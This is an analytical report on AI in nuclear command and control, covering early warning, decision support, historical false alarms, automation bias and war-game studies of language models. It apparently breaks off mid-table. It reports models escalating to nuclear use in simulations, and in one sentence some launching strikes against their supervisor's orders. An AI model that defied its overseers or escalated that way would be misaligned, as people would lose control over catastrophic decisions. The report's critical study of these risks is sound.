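The time AI saves helps only if leaders use it to think. Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Faster staff work could give the president more time to decide, but it could also lead officers to expect a faster answer. Shanahan thinks the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits, and Peters quotes this judgment without disputing it.

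AI could also protect the networks that carry warnings and orders. Anomaly-detection software learns what normal traffic looks like, including which machines exchange messages and how often, and flags anything unusual. It may catch new kinds of attack that written rules would miss. Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* reports that Strategic Command's head wanted this kind of help while keeping a human in the loop. Software that only alerted an engineer would be slower but safer than software that could cut a suspicious link by itself, which might block a genuine order after a false alarm.

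Maintenance technicians usually replace a part on a fixed schedule or after it breaks. A model trained on sensor readings and past failures can estimate when a part will fail, so technicians can replace it shortly beforehand. This would keep more weapons in service and waste fewer good parts.

Planning software could give a president more choices. If planners have prepared only large strikes, a president who wants a limited response has to improvise or do nothing. Software could work out the routes, timing and likely damage for many smaller strikes, including non-nuclear ones. Lin gives the example of a cruise missile's flight path, which planners can work out before any conflict begins.

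Peters wants models to predict how an enemy would respond. The software would combine profiles of Chinese leaders with China's assumed objectives, the forces on both sides and how much each side thinks it has at stake. In his invented example, the United States destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on the Guam base and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. In another scenario, the president has ordered a nuclear reply to a Chinese nuclear attack, and the model compares strike options by how likely each is to end the war or cause a full-scale nuclear response. Commanders would treat the result as "a single input".

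Lin adds that AI could help prevent an unauthorized launch. The US Department of Defense continuously evaluates people with nuclear duties for problems such as debt, drug misuse and security violations. A model could search this large volume of information and flag cases for a human to review. Software could also check people's identity at the entrance to a weapons site, for example by the way they walk, though a system that wrongly turned away an authorized officer could delay a valid order.

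### What is in use and what is only proposed

Lin wrote in 2025 that it was not publicly known how any specific country used AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command. This is still nearly true, though cybersecurity is the clearest exception. In 2026 Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that the Pentagon was making progress on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but that nuclear operations generally were "taking a back seat". The Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

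Strategic Command's statements are mostly about the future. In testimony quoted by Saalman, Cotton mentioned opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", so a gap evidently remained in March 2025. Correll also says the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in fielding new technology, and he blames programs that never mature and agencies that do not share their data. Salem, in *STRATCOM*, reports that Correll listed NC3 modernization and AI integration together, but this does not establish that the AI is for NC3. Cotton (2025), in *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*, also lists global strike and electromagnetic spectrum operations among the command's responsibilities, so some of the AI may be for those.

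Saalman's survey covers many American, Chinese and Indian weapons, but much of it concerns systems that could use AI rather than ones known to use it. She writes that AI "would" improve the precision of China's DF-26 missile and that the H-20 bomber "may" have some AI. Chinese discussions of AI do not mention the country's submarine-launched missiles. In the United States, an Air Force center lists the nuclear command system's radio receivers and voice conferencing as possible uses for AI.

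Public information about Russia, Britain and France mostly covers their attitudes toward AI in nuclear command. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) found that all five recognized nuclear-weapon states see value in AI for situational awareness, early detection of threats and decision support. Her evidence came from literature reviews and confidential meetings with experts, so it does not show what equipment these states have. She also found little public information about nuclear uses of AI outside the United States.

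| Use | Country | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, rule-based automation in NC3 | The five recognized nuclear-weapon states | In use | Saltini |
| Cybersecurity of NC3 | United States | Some progress by 2026 | War on the Rocks |
| Maintenance and intelligence work on the B-52H bomber | United States | Indications of use | Saalman |
| Design, manufacture and upkeep of warheads | United States | Official strategy | Saalman |
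| Faster human decision-making at Strategic Command | United States | Planned | Cotton's testimony, quoted by Saalman |
| Forecasts of enemy reactions | United States | Proposed | Peters |
| Screening and identifying people with access to weapons | United States | Proposed for nuclear sites | *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* |
| Combining data from several radars | China | Research since 2015, not specifically nuclear | Saalman |
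| Predicting the course of hypersonic glide vehicles | China | Reported research | Saalman |
| Production of nuclear-capable missiles | India | In use, according to a laboratory director | Saalman |
| Warning and decision support | Russia, United Kingdom, France | Interest, but no specific system identified | Saltini |

### Lin's principles as a test

Lin proposes five principles. Humans should remain the most important element in nuclear command. Governments should judge a country's use of AI together with the rest of its nuclear posture. They are unlikely to reach acceptable agreements limiting AI, because they could not verify compliance. Each state can still reduce the risks from its own use of AI. In some settings, AI can increase human control.

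The principle about agreements supports people who oppose wider international limits, since a government that gave up useful software could not tell whether its rivals had done the same. Correll's view of the competition also supports them. He says the first country to fully harness AI responsibly, for tasks from sensing to command and control, will have "a profound, possibly existential advantage". But Saltini warns that the fear of falling behind could push states to adopt systems before anyone has shown them to be reliable. Lin recommends that governments restrain themselves, so his analysis is an argument against relying on treaties rather than against limits.

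He offers six conditions that make a use of AI less risky:

- Mistakes would have minor consequences.
- Commercial firms are developing something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- They can check it against a known right answer.
- The rest of the system still works if the AI fails.
- Some independent safeguard can prevent the worst result.

Lin does not think these criteria can be combined into a score, but the more of them a use of AI meets, the more sense it makes. Predictive maintenance does very well on them because airlines and factories have similar needs, a part either fails or does not, and technicians can return to a fixed schedule if the model stops working. Choosing targets in advance, unlike choosing them during an attack, also leaves time for review.

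Peters's forecasting model does badly because a mistake could lead to nuclear war and there are no past attacks on Hainan against which to check its 68 percent figure. Even after a real attack, one outcome would not be enough to tell whether the 2 percent estimate for Hawaii had been right. Lin warns that AI is poorly suited to subjective judgments such as determining intent.

Peters could reply that human planners have no such record either. They already guess how China would respond, and a model might at least make them state their assumptions and consider reactions they had overlooked. This is a good argument for using a model in peacetime exercises, where planners have weeks to question the result. In a crisis, an exact-looking percentage could easily influence a commander more than the evidence justifies.

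The minutes saved by faster software matter most to a government that might launch on warning, and much less to one prepared to wait and retaliate from submarines. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should scrap its silo-based missiles, but he notes that doing so would reduce the danger from false warnings, since there would be no need to launch them before an attack destroyed them. A change of nuclear posture could therefore gain far more time than faster software, though it would be much harder to get through Congress and the armed forces. A government could also do both.

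Better surveillance can create new dangers even when it works. Saalman cites a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which argued that AI-assisted reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when countries do not trust each other. It also raised the concern that American technology for tracking mobile missile launchers would threaten China's ability to retaliate. Similarly, a 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggested exploring road-mobile missiles because AI and better sensors might make American submarines easier to find. If each side thinks the other can find its weapons, both have more reason to strike first in a crisis.

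### Shanahan's objection

Shanahan agrees with Strategic Command that people must decide on nuclear use, and he does not want to halt the adoption of AI. He expects clear value and little risk from AI in warhead design, weapon safety and scientific discovery. He objects to judging AI only by how close it is to the launch decision, because errors can pass from one system to another.

A maintenance model, for example, might wrongly predict that many missiles are about to fail. The error enters a readiness report, and planning software then drops every option that uses those missiles. The president sees a shorter list, and nobody in the room knows that the maintenance model affected it. People may have approved each step, and the president still makes the final decision.

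Officials who applied Lin's conditions to one program at a time would not easily catch this problem. The maintenance model and the planning software might each pass even if their combination was dangerous. Testing the combination is also difficult. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, and Shanahan writes that no current simulation can capture the whole NC3 enterprise in a real crisis. He wants governments to study how AI in ordinary military and intelligence systems could influence nuclear decisions, and to have specialists try to make the systems fail.

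He is more worried about AI agents, programs that can act across several networks without a person directing each step. Their behavior could be hard to predict, and he doubts whether NC3 can ever include them safely. He thinks even talking about adopting AI is risky, because a rival who believes that the United States is reducing human oversight may become more nervous, whether or not the belief is true. This is awkward for Strategic Command, which has to use its public statements to persuade Congress that AI is important and other governments that people are still in charge.

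### Which benefits need AI near the decision

Most of the benefits can be had without putting AI close to the launch decision. Technicians can use it to maintain missiles, security officers to screen staff, and engineers to watch networks for intruders. Planners can use it in peacetime to prepare smaller strike options, which people then check. Using AI to get earlier warning from intelligence, as Correll describes, is somewhat closer to the decision, but it may leave analysts days to look for other evidence. Shanahan's objection applies to all these uses, so staff would need to record where each AI output goes and be able to redo the assessment without it.

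Two benefits do require using AI close to the launch decision: faster analysis of sensor data during an attack and forecasts of the enemy's reaction during a crisis. Faster analysis could save critical minutes, but errors in the warning data could mislead both the software and its users. The evidence for both benefits is thin. Correll and Cotton give no measurement of the time saved, and Peters gives no evidence that a model predicts nuclear crises better than people do.

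Even the broader official texts would allow these two uses. A government could accept the allied formula of 2022 or Mexico's UN resolution and keep its software, provided people controlled and oversaw it. Some officials might still object, as Russia has, to undefined terms.

Saltini's proposal would rule out more uses of AI. In 2023 she called for the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to agree on a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models into NC3. She considered large language models exceptionally risky because they are opaque and unreliable. The moratorium would probably exclude the language models that Peters wants to use for studying escalation, at least inside NC3, while allowing most maintenance and cybersecurity tools. In September 2025, Shanahan still found language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for nuclear intelligence analysis. Models have improved since then, but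 there are almost no real nuclear crises to test them on.

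## AI in early warning and decision support: whether control of the final order is enough

A president can keep sole control of the launch order and still give it because a computer made a mistake. Some pledges of human control cover only that order. Those pledges are enough if the president, or one of the officers who brief him, would notice the mistake in time.

Software could mislead these people in several ways. The simplest is a false detection, in which a sensor or the program that reads its signals reports missiles that do not exist. Software could also miss a real attack. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that a government afraid of missing a stealthy attack may automate more of its warning system, and do it faster.

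A program can also detect a real launch but misjudge who fired or where the missile is going. In March 1980, Soviet forces launched missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. American sensors detected them correctly, but the possible landing area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a White House memo (Odom, 1980). Officers convened an emergency conference and ended it five minutes later, once they knew the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

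Bad data can cause either error. Su and colleagues point out that an enemy could tamper with a model's training data, and that staff might not notice the damage because the model is opaque. Shanahan expects enemies to fake recordings of political and military leaders, and to use language models to write disinformation that distorts the signs of coming war that intelligence agencies watch for. Such deception would work even against a state with no AI in its nuclear command system.

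Decision-support software can mislead a leader by leaving out an option, or by making a confident recommendation without reasons that anyone can check. Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in internet governance, who thinks this opacity would make people doubt the system in an emergency, while most American writers worry more that people would believe it.

### Four false alarms

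The warning crews at NORAD have long experience with ambiguous signals. Their satellites have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also pick up other sources of heat. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), records 147 conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or about two a week. Only four events in that period led to the next level of conference, which brings in senior officers. None reached the last level, which includes the president, and none was an attack.

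One of the four took place on 9 November 1979. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow entered the live warning system. The attack appeared on screens at NORAD, at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which at the time ran the bombers and land-based missiles. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Wright (2015) writes that the simulated attack had every sign of an all-out strike, unlike the false warnings operators had seen before. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard.

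According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight to conclude that no attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives six minutes and explains that satellite data had not confirmed any missiles. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of tests had not reproduced the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Even conventional software can therefore fail in ways that engineers cannot explain afterwards.

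Whether AI would have made the 1979 NORAD false alarm worse depends on where in the warning chain it got its data. Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the exercise data for a real attack. A realistic exercise contains everything the sensors would show, so someone has to look outside the data to see that it is false. Lin is right if the AI receives the same data as the screens. But the simulated data entered at NORAD's computers, after the sensors, and the satellites had detected no attack. Software with its own connection to the satellites could have detected the contradiction.

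The next failure was in the messages between command posts. NORAD tested its lines to the other posts by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty circuit began replacing some zeros with twos. The screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2 missiles and then 200, and within two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

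Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the failure to President Jimmy Carter in a memo, the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD's screen never showed the false numbers, because its data arrived by a different route. The screens at the other posts could also display signals from the sensors. They showed none, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. Hart and Goldwater found that the officers also had doubts because the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack and differed between command posts.

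The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure for an emergency conference was still running. NORAD changed its software to catch a repeat of the error, but three days later, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault, the false messages went out again and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. Strategic Air Command then told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the aircraft.

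During one of these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a call in the night about a Soviet attack. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote in 1996 that the first call reported 250 missiles and the second 2,200. By his account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. The figure of 2,200 looks like a product of the faulty circuit, which would support the later date, but 250 does not, and Gates blamed exercise tapes.

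Official accounts differ on how dangerous these false alarms were. The senators concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly at every step. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, states that false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both conclusions can be true. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger", even though there was no military confrontation at the time. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that officers might have gone further if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if political tensions had been severe.

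Tensions were severe on 26 September 1983, the night of Stanislav Petrov's false alarm. Soviet leaders feared American plans to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The warning computer reported one missile and then four more because a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as the heat of rockets, according to *Nuclear Near Miss* (Johnson's Russia List).

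According to Physics Today, Petrov doubted the warning mainly because it showed so few missiles, and he also distrusted the satellites. The ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because they could not have seen the missiles until some minutes after launch. He relied mostly on his understanding of what an American attack would be meant to achieve, which the satellite's software did not have. His reasoning was good, although it could have failed against an enemy who began with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

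A wrong report from Petrov would probably not have caused a launch by itself, because Soviet officers had procedures for verifying alerts. But Sweeney reports that Petrov was still convinced thirty years later that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack.

In January 1995, Russian radar detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. The sensors worked properly, but the rocket's early flight resembled that of a submarine-launched missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch in a diplomatic message, but the message had not reached the radar crews, so neither they nor their computers had the information needed to identify the rocket. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before officers saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Accounts disagree about how seriously Russian leaders took the alert.

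### What a second source is worth

In 1979 and 1980, American officers rejected the alarms largely because they could check them against sensors unaffected by the fault. A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much such a check can help.

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning channel detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, and the channel would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Because attacks are so rare, only about 1 percent of its alarms (99 of 10,099) would be real, even though it gives a false alarm only once every 27 years on average.

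Now suppose there is a second channel of the same quality, and officers believe an alarm only if both channels report an attack. If the two are fully independent, both will detect about 98 of the 100 attacks. The chance that both give a false alarm on the same day is one in 10,000 times one in 10,000, or one in 100 million. About 98 of every 99 alarms on both channels would therefore be real, or 99 percent.

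If the second channel only reprocesses the data from the first, it repeats the same mistakes. Its agreement adds no evidence, and the chance that an alarm is real stays near 1 percent. Real systems probably fall between this case and full independence, because two channels may share a computer, a communications line or a set of training data. The table includes two such cases.

| Second channel | Attacks reported, per 100 million days | False alarms, per 100 million days | Chance that an alarm is real |
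|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Fully independent | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Repeats 1 in 100 of the first channel's false alarms | 98 | 101 | 49% |
| Repeats 1 in 10 of them | 98 | 1,001 | 9% |
| Only reprocesses the same data | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |

If the second channel repeats just one in a hundred of the first channel's false alarms, an alarm on both is as likely to be false as real.

The main danger of using AI to merge sources is that it can hide whether the evidence is independent. Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data into one estimate can improve accuracy, but an officer who sees only "97 percent likely" cannot tell whether this rests on two separate sources or on one source counted twice. If a second model trained on the same data agrees with the first, officers may take this as confirmation when it is mostly repetition.

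Staff can keep much of the benefit if data from at least one sensor reaches them without passing through the merging software, as it did for the officers in June 1980. Saltini similarly finds AI most beneficial in narrow functions with built-in redundancy and oversight. In the calculation, a backup helps only if it can fail separately, so a second copy of the same model would add little.

The chance of an attack also changes with politics. If it rises to one in a thousand during a severe crisis, an alarm on a single channel would be real about 91 percent of the time. Leaders are then right to take an alarm more seriously. But nobody knows the true chance, and leaders who overestimate it will readily believe a false alarm. This supports Sagan's point that the outcome of the 1979 and 1980 false alarms depended partly on the political calm at the time.

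### Whether people would question the software

An independent source helps only if people check it and are willing to act on it. Lin and Shanahan both warn of automation bias, which Shanahan expects to be worst in a crisis, when people are short of time, under stress and faced with ambiguous information. Neither offers evidence from nuclear command, and experiments on warning crews would be hard to carry out and publish. The best available evidence comes from other tasks.

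In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students carried out a simulated flight task. All of them had instruments, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to point out, compared with about 3 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although their instruments contradicted it and they had been told the instruments were fully reliable.

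This result is worrying for early warning because the students had an independent source in front of them and often did not use it. But they were not professionals, nobody's life was at stake, and an experienced crew might have done better.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to military work. In an experiment published in 2024, they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among people who knew the most. If officials respond the same way, a short introduction to a new system could make them trust it more than they should. However, the participants were members of the public, and the experiment did not reproduce the pressure of a nuclear alarm.

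The false alarms seem to be limited evidence against automation bias, even though the people in charge rejected what their screens showed. If everyone had believed a false alarm and retaliated, they would have started a nuclear war, so the historical record could contain only alarms that somebody stopped or that leaders chose to wait out. American crews also acted on the warnings at first. Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert its bombers on any indication of attack, and it did so twice in four days. Its commanders defended this as a reversible precaution that protects aircraft on the ground, and the senators agreed. But a rival might see bombers starting their engines without knowing that they will stay on the ground.

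Crews can also trust a system too little. Brown told Carter that he wanted to ensure repeated false alarms did not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, raised the opposite concern after the 1979 incident, complaining of a "complacency" about handling false alerts. Training therefore has to make people skeptical of a warning without making them dismiss it. An opaque model makes this harder because it gives them little basis for telling a good warning from a bad one.

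### Which pledges reach warning and advice

Human control of the final order is not enough, because a president with only a few minutes to decide can do little to check the warning. In 1979 and 1980, officers determined that the alarms were false before anyone woke the president. Several of the pledges do not cover this warning stage.

The Biden-Xi sentence and India's statement to the First Committee cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and section 1638 covers only what happens after that decision, so none of the three applies to the warning stage.

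The 2022 allied formula, which the Seoul summit text repeats, may reach further because it includes critical actions "informing" the decision. Shanahan observes that the relevant sentence in the 2022 paper does not mention AI, so it should apply to older software too. Judging whether an attack is real surely counts as critical. It is harder to say whether merging the radar data or writing the intelligence summary that makes an attack seem likely also counts.

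Even where the formula applies, it does not specify what the human must do. An officer would add little protection unless he could see the underlying sensor data and had the authority to contradict the software. Lin finds it unclear whether promises to keep a human in "the loop" cover the assessment of warning information.

Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) point out in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that, in the 2022 paper, the three governments also committed to procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider their options. A president with enough time could ask where a warning came from. But this commitment does not mention AI either, and it sets no minimum time.

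The same SIPRI study helps explain why the United States removed the "informing and executing" formula from its Political Declaration in 2023. American consultations with allies had suggested that AI in nuclear forces needed "much more discussion". These governments therefore probably had no settled view of how the formula applied to warning software, although the Seoul summit adopted the formula the following year.

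The UN resolution on nuclear command has the broadest scope, since it applies to NC3 systems as a whole. But states define NC3 differently. According to the October 2025 study by Su, Wan and colleagues, the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and decision-making, while in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems. Ordinary intelligence software may fall outside both definitions, although its output can reach a nuclear briefing. Of the existing texts, only the "informing" formula could cover such software, and only if a government accepted that the software's contribution was critical.

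### Whether better AI would cut false alarms

Supporters of AI in early warning can answer that the old systems were bad and that better software might have prevented several of these alarms. A program trained on normal messages could have flagged the stray twos of June 1980 at once. Soviet engineers rewrote the warning software after 1983 to filter out more reflected sunlight, and a model trained on many satellite images might do this better. In 1995, software that compared radar tracks with notices of planned launches might have found Norway's notice.

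Humans make mistakes too. If Petrov was right about his colleagues, the Soviet Union was lucky that he was on duty. A good model would work the same way on every shift. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion in the command posts even after officers had recognized the data as false, and they asked whether crews could have dealt with a real attack that followed a stream of false data. Software that quickly traced the false messages to their source would have helped.

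This is a good argument for adding AI to a warning system, but a weaker one for replacing independent channels with AI. In the illustrative example, a model that cut the single channel's false alarms to a tenth would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 1 percent to 9 percent, and cutting them to a hundredth would raise it to about 50 percent. To match a fully independent second channel, the model would have to cut false alarms to a ten-thousandth while still detecting attacks equally well. That is difficult because the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to make a system less sensitive.

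Governments could test part of this now. The American system alone produced thousands of records of harmless events in the 18 months that the senators examined. Engineers could run a model on such records, or silently alongside the existing system, and count its mistakes. Live testing alone would take too long. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system gives fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 days, engineers would need about 30,000 days without one, or 82 years. They would have to rely on difficult past cases, such as reflected sunlight and falling rocket parts.

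Testing whether the model detects real attacks is harder, because engineers would have to use simulations. A model that has learned to recognize simulated attacks could mistake test data like that behind the 1979 false alarm for a real attack.

Comparing how warning crews perform with and without AI would do most to settle the dispute. A government could give experienced crews exercises with planted faults, including simulated data in the live system, conflicting numbers at different posts and wrong model outputs marked as high-confidence. Some crews would use the AI and others would not. Observers would record how many faults and real attacks in the exercises each group recognized, and how long it took. They would also need to check whether the model failed on the same cases as the older sensors, because a second source is less useful if it repeats the first one's errors. If crews with AI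 caught more faults without missing more attacks, a pledge limited to the final order would look less dangerous. If they caught fewer faults, such a pledge would not protect the stage at which people stopped the American alarms. No nuclear-armed state has published such a comparison.

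## What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

If officers tend to accept a machine's advice, then what a language model would advise in a nuclear crisis matters. Researchers have studied this since 2024, mostly by having models play leaders or advisers in war games. The best-known result comes from 21 games at King's College London. The university's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of them.

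### The King's College London games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a much larger army and a leader who liked taking risks.

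Payne wrote seven scenarios: a test of a country's alliances, a race for minerals, two contests between a rising and a declining power, a feared first strike, a threat to the regime and a standoff over territory. Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described in words, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. Each option had a number hidden from the models. The side with the higher number generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

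Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, even one as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

The table shows how far each model went. The percentages are shares of 14 appearances per model, because a game against itself counts twice.

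| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a threat of strategic attack or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against the other two models | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with the circumstances. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical level in 17 percent of its appearances and lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight games. In the race for minerals, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a tactical strike and won. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure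 from that of the scenario.

Claude often threatened the enemy's cities but never chose to attack them. It wrote that such a threat "demonstrates our resolve without actually using strategic weapons". Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game about a feared first strike. Its explanation began, "The window for preemptive action is closing." Payne had written almost exactly that sentence in the prompt, and had also written that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini's choice is therefore weak evidence of what it would do without such encouragement.

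No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground. The mildest action they took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 percent of choices. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that the models may regard any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules gave a player who cared only about winning little reason to concede. A side that made a concession while its opponent stood firm would lose territory. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but an all-out attack could still win the game unless both sides launched one in the same turn.

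### What the 95 percent counts

Payne classed any action numbered 450 or higher as tactical use. Action 450 is a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, but two of the higher-numbered actions are threats. Action 850 is a threat to destroy major cities unless the enemy surrenders, and action 950 is a final warning before a strategic strike. A game in which a side made one of these threats but nobody launched a nuclear strike would still count as tactical use, so the share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be below 95 percent.

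The 95 percent figure is also a share of games rather than of decisions. The games averaged about 16 turns, giving the two sides about 31 choices in total. If each choice had an independent 10 percent chance of reaching 450, about 96 percent of games would reach it at least once. According to a forum essay, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, even the most aggressive model reached that level in at most 11 percent of its actions. That is still a lot of nuclear use, but far less than if a model recommended a strike 95 percent of the time.

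The essay mainly criticizes the accidents, which could only make an action more severe. There were 46 of them, and they caused two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen only a final warning in one of those two games, and in the other several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The 14 percent in the table is therefore not evidence that GPT-5.2 would choose all-out war. Claude's zero may also be partly luck, since an accident that raised its action by two steps would have turned its usual threat against cities into an attack on them. Payne explains what happened in both GPT-5.2 games, but elsewhere he writes that GPT "proved willing" to reach the top of the scale.

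In the paper, opponents backed down after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions with an observable response, including mere announcements. For tactical use and above, the paper gives 18 percent in the main text and 14 percent in an appendix. Payne's own essay about the study, King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, wrongly applies the 25 percent to tactical nuclear use, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) repeats the error. All three percentages support the conclusion that nuclear threats rarely worked in these games.

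### Earlier games, and the missing comparison with people

In the first widely cited experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat. In each simulation, one model controlled eight imaginary nations, and the scenario began in peacetime, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model escalated at the start and then followed no predictable pattern. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer models in 2025, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders,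 and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

None of this shows that models are more dangerous than human leaders. It is unfair to compare the models' choices with leaders' restraint since 1945, because people playing Payne's game would also know that nobody could die. A fair comparison would have experienced people play the same scenarios under the same rules, and Payne had no such group.

Two other studies included people. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario. The game had no nuclear options. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), every model chose more severe actions in the second round of a geopolitical simulation than in the first. The human participants also escalated, and were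 in the middle of the range. This limited evidence suggests that some models are more aggressive than people in some games, but it does not show how much more likely any of them would be to use a nuclear weapon.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to calling these experiments war games. They argue that war games are for studying how people think under pressure, whereas a game between models provides data on models. They suggest that models escalate because they learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve and has much less about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials discuss their doubts in private. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie admit that it is uncertain,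 and nobody outside the AI companies can check it against the training data.

### The same model under different rules

GPT-5.2 was tested in three of these studies, so comparing them can show how much experimental design matters. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (August 2026), Touchent asked nine models to advise an imaginary country on the last move of a game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them would destroy the opponent and guarantee victory, with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the choice as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

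*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote the scenarios and gave each version to each model five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model recommended one of five courses of action for a real nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

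| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
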